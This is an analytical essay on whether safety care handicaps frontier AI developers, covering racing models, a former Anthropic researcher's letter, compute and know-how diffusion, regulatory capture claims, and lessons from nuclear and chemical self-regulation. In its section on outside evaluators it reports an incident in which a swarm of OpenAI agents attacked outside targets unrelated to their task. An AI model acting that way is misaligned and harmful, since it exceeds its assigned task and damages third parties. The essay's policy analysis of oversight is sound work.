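Suppose two developers start level on some index of capability, and one of them stops work for three months. If capability doubles every six months of work, the other developer becomes 1.4 times as capable as the one that paused, and that ratio holds indefinitely. If instead the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the ratio is still 1.4 after six months, but it reaches 2.3 by about month 20 and is above 4 by month 25.

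In both cases, however, the developer that paused reaches every level of capability exactly three months after its rival. Acceleration makes those three months a larger gap in capability. The larger gap matters most if the leader can use the time to do something that the follower cannot later undo, such as signing up most of the customers or buying most of the available computing power.

If care always slows a developer down, the delay itself grows. Suppose progress is steady and a careful developer always works 10% more slowly than its rival. It is three months behind after two and a half years and six months behind after five. The compounding argument is therefore much stronger against permanent slowness than against an occasional pause.

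It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. But developers read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and sometimes train their models on the output of rivals' models (distillation). If a follower closed a tenth of the remaining gap each month, a three-month delay would shrink to less than one month within a year. So a pause leads to a permanent gap when the leader's past research speeds up its new research enough to widen the gap faster than the follower's learning narrows it. Both rates may be changing, so it is risky to rely on how quickly followers caught up in earlier years.

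### Selection, and Zarkesh's letter

Competition could also make the industry less careful even if no developer decides to take less care. Suppose careful and careless developers begin with half the market each, and the careless ones grow 5% faster every quarter. After three years the careful ones have 36%. Investors and ambitious recruits may follow the growth and widen the gap. Voluntary safety research could even widen it further, if each new safeguard slows the careful companies that adopt it while careless ones ignore it.

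Selection can also work inside a company, when managers who ship projects on time get promoted and engineers who object to the schedule eventually leave.

This argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position. People in the industry often describe the company as relatively careful, and it had the top-ranked public model in November 2026. Either care slows a developer less than the argument assumes, or Anthropic stayed ahead by giving up some of its care.

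The second explanation is close to the one in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic as a researcher in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better off. He thinks that Anthropic was founded sincerely and selects for altruistic people, and that the problem is what these people conclude. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they reason, then keeping it ahead is altruistic. This makes it easier to justify a compromise on safety that helps the company stay ahead. He writes that decisions that risked falling behind had to clear a very high bar.

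Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He says safety policies also gave way to competition. His examples include Anthropic's reversal of the data-retention rule it had introduced with Fable 5 and its removal of a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also reported the pledge's removal.

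Zarkesh believes that Anthropic also sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers better models to distil, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also says that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because its reason for racing weakens as they become more trustworthy. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a fixed number. If Zarkesh is right, racing increases it, because each developer needs a low opinion of the others to justify racing.

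His proposed remedy is trust between developers, and he praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. He calls this "a true olive branch", because developers guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. In the racing model, however, rivals who learn how close they are to each other may cut more corners. The disclosure is more likely to help if an agreement to slow down follows.

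The letter is good evidence of how the reasoning looked to one person who worked under it. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic accelerated the whole field, because Zarkesh doesn't estimate how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved otherwise. Others at Anthropic have also described the pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the same month that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

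Staff elsewhere seem to feel caught in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They would hardly need such tools if they could slow down alone without being put at a disadvantage.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic answers that a company needs to be at the frontier to influence what happens there. Amodei told Chang that the value of being the leading company lay in "the ability to pull the ecosystem along with us". He said some rivals copy a good practice because they admire it, and others do so grudgingly because they would look bad if they refused. At the end of November, though not in reply to Zarkesh, Amodei (2026) conceded "a real tension" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because a leader can pull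 rivals harder towards safer practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

Amodei adds in a note that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. This is a significant concession, because the less influence a company loses by falling to second place, the harder it is to justify weakening a precaution to stay first. He does not estimate that loss, and it would be hard to measure.

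EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's standards may have little effect on other developers without trust and cooperation. This seems too strong as a general rule, since rivals did build interpretability teams after Anthropic's team attracted recruits. But rivals could benefit from copying interpretability research, whereas if Anthropic delays, they gain nothing similar by delaying too, and a competitor that distrusts Anthropic may use the time to catch up.

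Amodei's September proposals divide along roughly that line. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei proposed limiting the rate of progress through coordination, which he said would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that expected care to win by itself would have less reason to wait for the others. By the end of November, however, Anthropic had also delayed a training run, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Zarkesh counts this among its "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". A developer at the frontier can therefore choose to wait, at least once, so competition does not always force it to drop its precautions.

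Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement. In the racing model's terms, Δ is too small to allow the care he thinks is needed, whichever American company leads.

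## The case that compute, capital and distribution decide

The racing model takes each team's capability as given. People who hold the third position argue that capability comes from computing power (compute), the money to pay for it, and distribution, meaning access to a large body of users. They argue that know-how spreads too fast for any company to keep it to itself, so developers differ mainly in what they can afford. In their view, safety helps a company, if at all, by giving it grounds to ask for rules that hurt its competitors.

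### How know-how leaks

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document internally titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a business from competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA, not to OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad published the leaked text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023), noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

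*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of their models. Only invention could put the developer ahead, and Epoch AI doubts that invention favours the poorer company. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for differences in prices.

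Followers can copy AI advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. But leaders also learn from followers, by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders and does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several times over, though not tenfold.

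The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by several months. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than the best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six on a stricter test. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. These figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, and because the leading companies hold some models back. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In cybersecurity, a British government institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate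 of six to seven months.

A shortage of compute could explain a lag of this length even if the two companies were equally well run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the research institute MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If that factor is g, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after ln 10 / ln g years, which is about ten months when g is 16 and seven when g is 60. An older estimate of g, about 3, would imply a lag of just over two years, so the result depends heavily on which estimate is right.

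Many customers may not notice when a model is a few months behind. Epoch AI reports that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. If models are that hard to tell apart, buyers will tend to choose on price or take whatever comes with software they already use. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues thought the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

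Sernau was right that know-how would spread, but the leaders have so far stayed ahead. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. By the time followers match one model, the leaders have produced a better one. The ability to keep producing new models therefore looks like a more durable advantage than any single model.

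Anthropic evidently thinks some of that ability is worth hiding. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Keeping such secrets requires disciplined staff and good security, so governance still matters even if the leakage argument is right.

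### Chips, power and money

If know-how spreads within months, the scarce resources are those that take years to build. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for that year. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the American data-centre programme is larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were at their peaks, and single sites will soon cost tens of billions of dollars.

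Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend holds, a company that starts building today to match the largest current training run will open its site when the largest run is about 25 times bigger. Dierickx and Cool's argument about assets that take time to accumulate therefore applies to computing capacity as well as to trust.

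But no single developer controls the supply of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A developer with enough money can rent from the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their compute faster than the world's total supply grew because their revenue and funding had grown quickly. Capital is therefore partly a result of earlier success, so anyone who attributes a company's success to its capital also has to explain how the company got that capital.

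Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, complicated the argument further on 4 December 2026 by attributing most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26, because the statement covers only most of the models.

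Kaplan's figures on OpenAI's models show how much training methods can improve a model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

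If algorithms matter this much, the organisations that find them matter too. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese daily 自由時報, noted that Anthropic has not disclosed which methods produced its gains. Some of the skill of finding such methods is presumably tacit. Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work.

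Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, a developer with the same labour as its rival but a tenth of the research compute progresses at about 35% of the rival's rate. To keep pace, it needs about 6.6 times as much effective labour, which includes help from AI. Doubling the effectiveness of the staff raises the rate of progress by 46%, compared with 37% for doubling compute. A well-run company can therefore make up for a modest shortage of compute but would struggle with a tenfold one. The model's exponents are assumptions, and they matter to a current dispute about how much of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research came from AI itself. METR attributed 80% of it to AI, while Tadepalli gets less than half once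 he counts the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add.

OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic got working later. If so, Anthropic's recent lead owes more to a technique that OpenAI had first than to anything distinctive about Anthropic. It would also mean that Anthropic, a rich and capable rival, took about a year to get the full benefit of a method it knew existed.

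None of this is specific to safety. Kaplan's account supports the importance of organisation much more than the importance of care, because an organisation can be very good at choosing experiments but poor at deciding when to stop one.

### Safety as a way to burden rivals

Sceptics also suggest that a company might profit from talking about safety because safety rules can hurt its rivals more than itself. The economists Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a dominant firm can gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs if it raises competitors' costs sufficiently more. Unlike in a price war, the firm does not need to take losses first or have more money than its rivals. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

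Their model has one dominant firm, with market share σ, and many small rivals. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' cost of producing one more unit by M and the dominant firm's average cost by A. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same and the rule leaves demand unchanged, the strategy pays when

M / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η)) > A.

The left side is the rise in the market price. ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price goes up, and η measures how strongly the small rivals expand. In an invented example where σ is 0.5, ε is 1 and η is 2, a rule that costs rivals $10 a unit raises the price by $5. A dominant firm whose own cost rises by $2 then gains $3 on each unit. If customers are more sensitive to price and ε is 5, the price rises by only $1.67 and the dominant firm loses $0.33 on each unit.

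Fixed costs can do similar damage by driving small firms out. A $20 million-a-year testing programme takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, and 20% at one with $100 million.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. The following month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, took a similarly commercial view of the later calls to slow down.

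Dario Amodei replied to the charge a week after Sacks made it. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million. This is a good reply on start-ups, because the exemption spares the companies that fixed compliance costs would burden most. It is less convincing for a large competitor with a weaker safety programme, which would have to spend more to comply.

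Anthropic's proposals since then are a better test of its motives. SB 53 counts a model as frontier if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations. 自由時報 reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Most of Anthropic's own 2026 models fall below the current threshold, so the change would probably cover many of them. It would still exclude several of the open-weight models that undercut Anthropic on price, since Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were trained with between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations. A company trying to burden its cheapest rivals would be unlikely to choose a threshold that excludes them.

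Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that by December Amodei was also proposing mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on self-improving AI. A speed limit would bind the leader first, but if it also bound the followers, it might stop them from overtaking the leader, so self-interest remains a possible motive.

A rule can benefit its sponsor and still be worth having. Salop and Scheffman count only the gains and losses of customers and firms, but a safety rule may mainly protect other people.

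### Meta and xAI as tests

Meta's record suggests that compute, capital and distribution do not decide on their own which AI developers lead. Meta had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, and more than three billion people used its apps every day. Yet its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and it reportedly discussed abandoning the largest, Behemoth. That June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also offered individual researchers very large sums.

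Meta's spending bought a rapid recovery. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February and less than three points behind OpenAI's best model at the time. Meta had brought in people who already knew how to do the work and given them authority, which GM did not do with NUMMI. But Meta did not take the lead. That summer Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the much poorer company Moonshot, came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of everything that Meta, xAI and Google then sold. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Moonshot had "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, and distillation played at most a small part in K3's performance.

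xAI is a cleaner test of compute alone. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and scored slightly higher, 150 to Grok's 147, with roughly an eighth of the training compute. The scores are too close to show that GPT-5 was better, but xAI clearly got much less from each operation.

Organisation is a plausible explanation for Meta's trouble. After leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks to improve the results, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved. If his account is right, the company failed at something close to safety culture, since managers cannot fix weaknesses that test results conceal. Meta also changed its position on open weights. Zuckerberg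 called open-source AI "the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was preparing closed models, with open versions to follow "eventually".

However, LeCun had fallen out with Meta over its research direction, and there are more technical explanations. Many researchers think that Meta was already making up for weak algorithms with extra compute when it trained Llama 3.1 in 2024. Choosing better algorithms is also an organisational skill, but a company could acquire it without becoming more careful about risk.

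Google fits the same pattern less clearly. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind's staff benefit less from AI in their research than Anthropic's do, partly because the organisation uses it less well. These cases show that a company can fall behind despite having plenty of compute and users, but not that it can lead without them. No developer as short of compute as Moonshot has yet taken first place.

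## The case that care pays only when outsiders enforce it

Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market first, yet they do not compete by skipping safety trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell an unsafe drug. They argue that these pressures are weaker for AI developers.

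People who hold the fourth position agree that care slows a developer down and that customers repay only part of its cost. But they think care would no longer put a developer at a disadvantage if outsiders such as inspectors, insurers, courts and fellow developers made carelessness expensive for every developer.

### Why the market pays for only some care

A market rewards safety properly only if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the seller understands the risks, and the people harmed can make the seller pay. AI meets none of these conditions well. A bank may notice that a model invents figures, but it can't easily find out whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power grid, and most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. Developers also have trouble measuring such risks, and an overconfident developer may leave out a precaution without realising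 that it matters.

The threat of lawsuits encourages care only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $100 million to society. But a developer that would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion saves only $20 million in expected damages, so on profit alone it would skip the precaution.

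Competition makes things worse. In another invented example, two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each earns 3, and if both are hasty, each earns 1. If only one is hasty, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. Haste earns 1 more than care whatever the other developer does, so both are hasty and each earns 1. Suppose an inspector fines a hasty developer 2. Haste then earns 1 less than care whatever the other developer does, so both are careful and each earns 3. Even a company that wanted only profit would welcome this rule. However, if the inspector catches haste less than half the time, the expected fine is below 1 and both developers go back to being hasty.

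Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss if others cheat, a small gain from cheating, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. The fine reduces the gain from cheating. Trust, which Zarkesh recommends, would not be enough in this example, because a developer certain that its rival would behave well would still earn more by cheating. Trust could help if the two expected to deal with each other for years.

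Askell and colleagues acknowledge that regulation is difficult because officials need to understand the technology, companies can move abroad, and a rule may come too late if AI advances quickly. They also concede that being first may be worth less than their argument assumes, since late entrants have done better in many industries.

### How nuclear operators policed one another

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." The standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this remark and describes the system the operators built as "communitarian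 regulation".

In December 1979 the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board is made up mainly of their chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO after the 2010 spill to see whether oil companies could copy it. There were then 26 utilities running 104 reactors on 66 sites, and INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing the report. They looked at how people behaved as well as at equipment, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

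INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant that the plant shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the owners of the top-rated plants in front of everyone. One chief executive called the method "management by embarrassment", according to Rees's book, as cited in Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012).

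The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the industry, covers damage to the operators' own plants and the cost of lost power. It had access to INPO's grades and charged highly rated sites less. It also required operators either to belong to INPO or to show that they had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none ever tried to do.

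The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, backed INPO's peer pressure with its power to close plants. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met the company's executives, without much success. Its concerns then prompted the commission to order a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting the plant, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. After years of failure, peer pressure began to work only once the plant had stopped earning money.

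Confidentiality made INPO's inspectors more candid. At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and noticed that they were worded tactfully because the chief executives who controlled INPO were nervous about what they might reveal. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and its president said that discussion became more open. But the public could not see INPO's grades.

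INPO's president told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. INPO can't take all the credit. Taylor and Wolak also point to mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and to new pricing rules that rewarded higher output. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

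Michael Morris was chief executive of American Electric Power, which owned a nuclear station in Michigan and dozens of other power plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports him saying that he always knew what was going on at the two reactors, but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units in Ohio. His remark helps to separate INPO's effect from that of the company's general culture, because he ran both kinds of plant but had to face his peers only about the reactors.

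AI developers would find some of this hard to copy. For much of INPO's history, state regulators set the price of nuclear power, so an operator gained little by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worry that operators have had more to gain since plants began selling into wholesale markets. By their figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs when power sells for $55 a megawatt-hour, and nearly $3 million an hour at $3,000, a price reached in Texas in the summer of 2011. At that price, an owner might put off repairing a doubtful valve. Before a launch, a frontier AI developer faces commercial pressure more like that on a plant owner during the Texas price spike than that on one selling at a regulated price.

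INPO also posted useful lessons from each inspection on a private website for all operators, without naming the plant. This was good for safety, but it meant an operator could not keep its operating experience to itself. And a top grade shared by 40% of sites fails Barney's test of rarity.

### Responsible Care and the missing inspector

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without most of INPO's mechanisms. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

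Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did.

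King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its line of business, and measured how much each firm improved from year to year.

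Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In the simpler statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In models that compared each firm or plant only with itself over time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. King and Lenox therefore found only weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm, and no sign that it made members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the pace picked up after 1990, mostly among non-members.

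There may be innocent explanations. Members might have reported their emissions more honestly or already made the easy cuts, and emissions are only one part of what the codes covered. But King and Lenox think some firms joined for protection, using the programme as a "smoke screen". A member with a poor record could point to the programme when regulators or neighbours complained, and outsiders could not easily tell it from a member that was really trying.

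They contrast the programme with INPO, which had fewer companies to monitor and a regulator's backing, and had twice shared its assessments with that regulator. They suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The chemical industry itself moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government rules, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

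AI developers' safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care than like INPO, because each company writes its own and mostly judges its own compliance. By King and Lenox's reasoning, a careless developer has at least as much reason as a careful one to publish a framework.

### What happened when inspectors came at random

Neither of these cases isolates the effect of enforcement. Nuclear operators differ from chemical companies in many ways, and firms chose whether to join Responsible Care. Offshore oil is a somewhat better comparison, because many of the same companies drill in both American and European waters. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters. The oil spill commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation, because the work was inherently dangerous in both places.

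A Californian programme of workplace inspections comes closer to an experiment. From 1996 to 2006 the state's safety agency inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, pairing them by industry and region. All were single-site firms. Random choice matters because agencies usually visit a workplace after an accident, when injuries are unusually high and would probably fall anyway.

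The study counted injuries from insurance claims rather than employers' injury logs. Inspectors often make employers keep better logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries that previously just went unrecorded. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

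They found no sign that firms lost business as a result. Over the period, 4.4% of the inspected firms closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Estimated employment was 2.7% higher in the inspected firms, payroll 0.5% higher and sales 0.2% higher, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

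The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have its list of the firms it had considered, so they picked similar firms themselves for the comparison group. For this reason, a review by the US Department of Labor rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of the savings were in indirect costs, such as lost production, which he estimated from an insurer's survey of executives. If he is roughly right, these firms had been passing up safety measures that would have paid for themselves. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap might explain why, since managers who are short of time put off work that is slow to show benefits. An inspector can then help a firm do what was already in its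 interest. However, the study did not record what firms spent to satisfy the inspectors, and small Californian workplaces are very different from frontier AI developers.

### Evaluators, audits and insurance for AI

Amodei's essay of September 2026 applied similar reasoning to AI. He was responding partly to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, much as McCarthy had told the utilities.

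Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would host a team of outside evaluators with employee-like access. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and he asked governments to require its rivals to do the same.

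The heads of rival companies responded to the essay within hours. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would also host evaluators with employee-like access, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, wrote only "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed too (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Of the three, only Altman is quoted making a specific promise. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

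Embedded evaluators could become the informed outsiders whom King and Lenox wanted, because they would see far more than someone who reads a published framework. But at Peach Bottom the inspectors had seen the problem for years, and the plant changed only after a regulator closed it. An evaluator who finds that a developer has broken a promise needs to report it to somebody who can stop a launch. No US federal agency had a comparable role for AI by early December 2026, although members of Congress had proposed one.

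In his November essay, Amodei asked for much of this to become law. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks a company that obeys them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. He also rejects the idea that liability alone would be enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

The slowness of political institutions is a difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares their response to AI to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a day to say hello. A body run by the companies could start sooner, as INPO did nine months after Three Mile Island. But developers that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, which is why Amodei says some forms of coordination will need the government's help. Competition law also limited how far the chemical association could punish its members.

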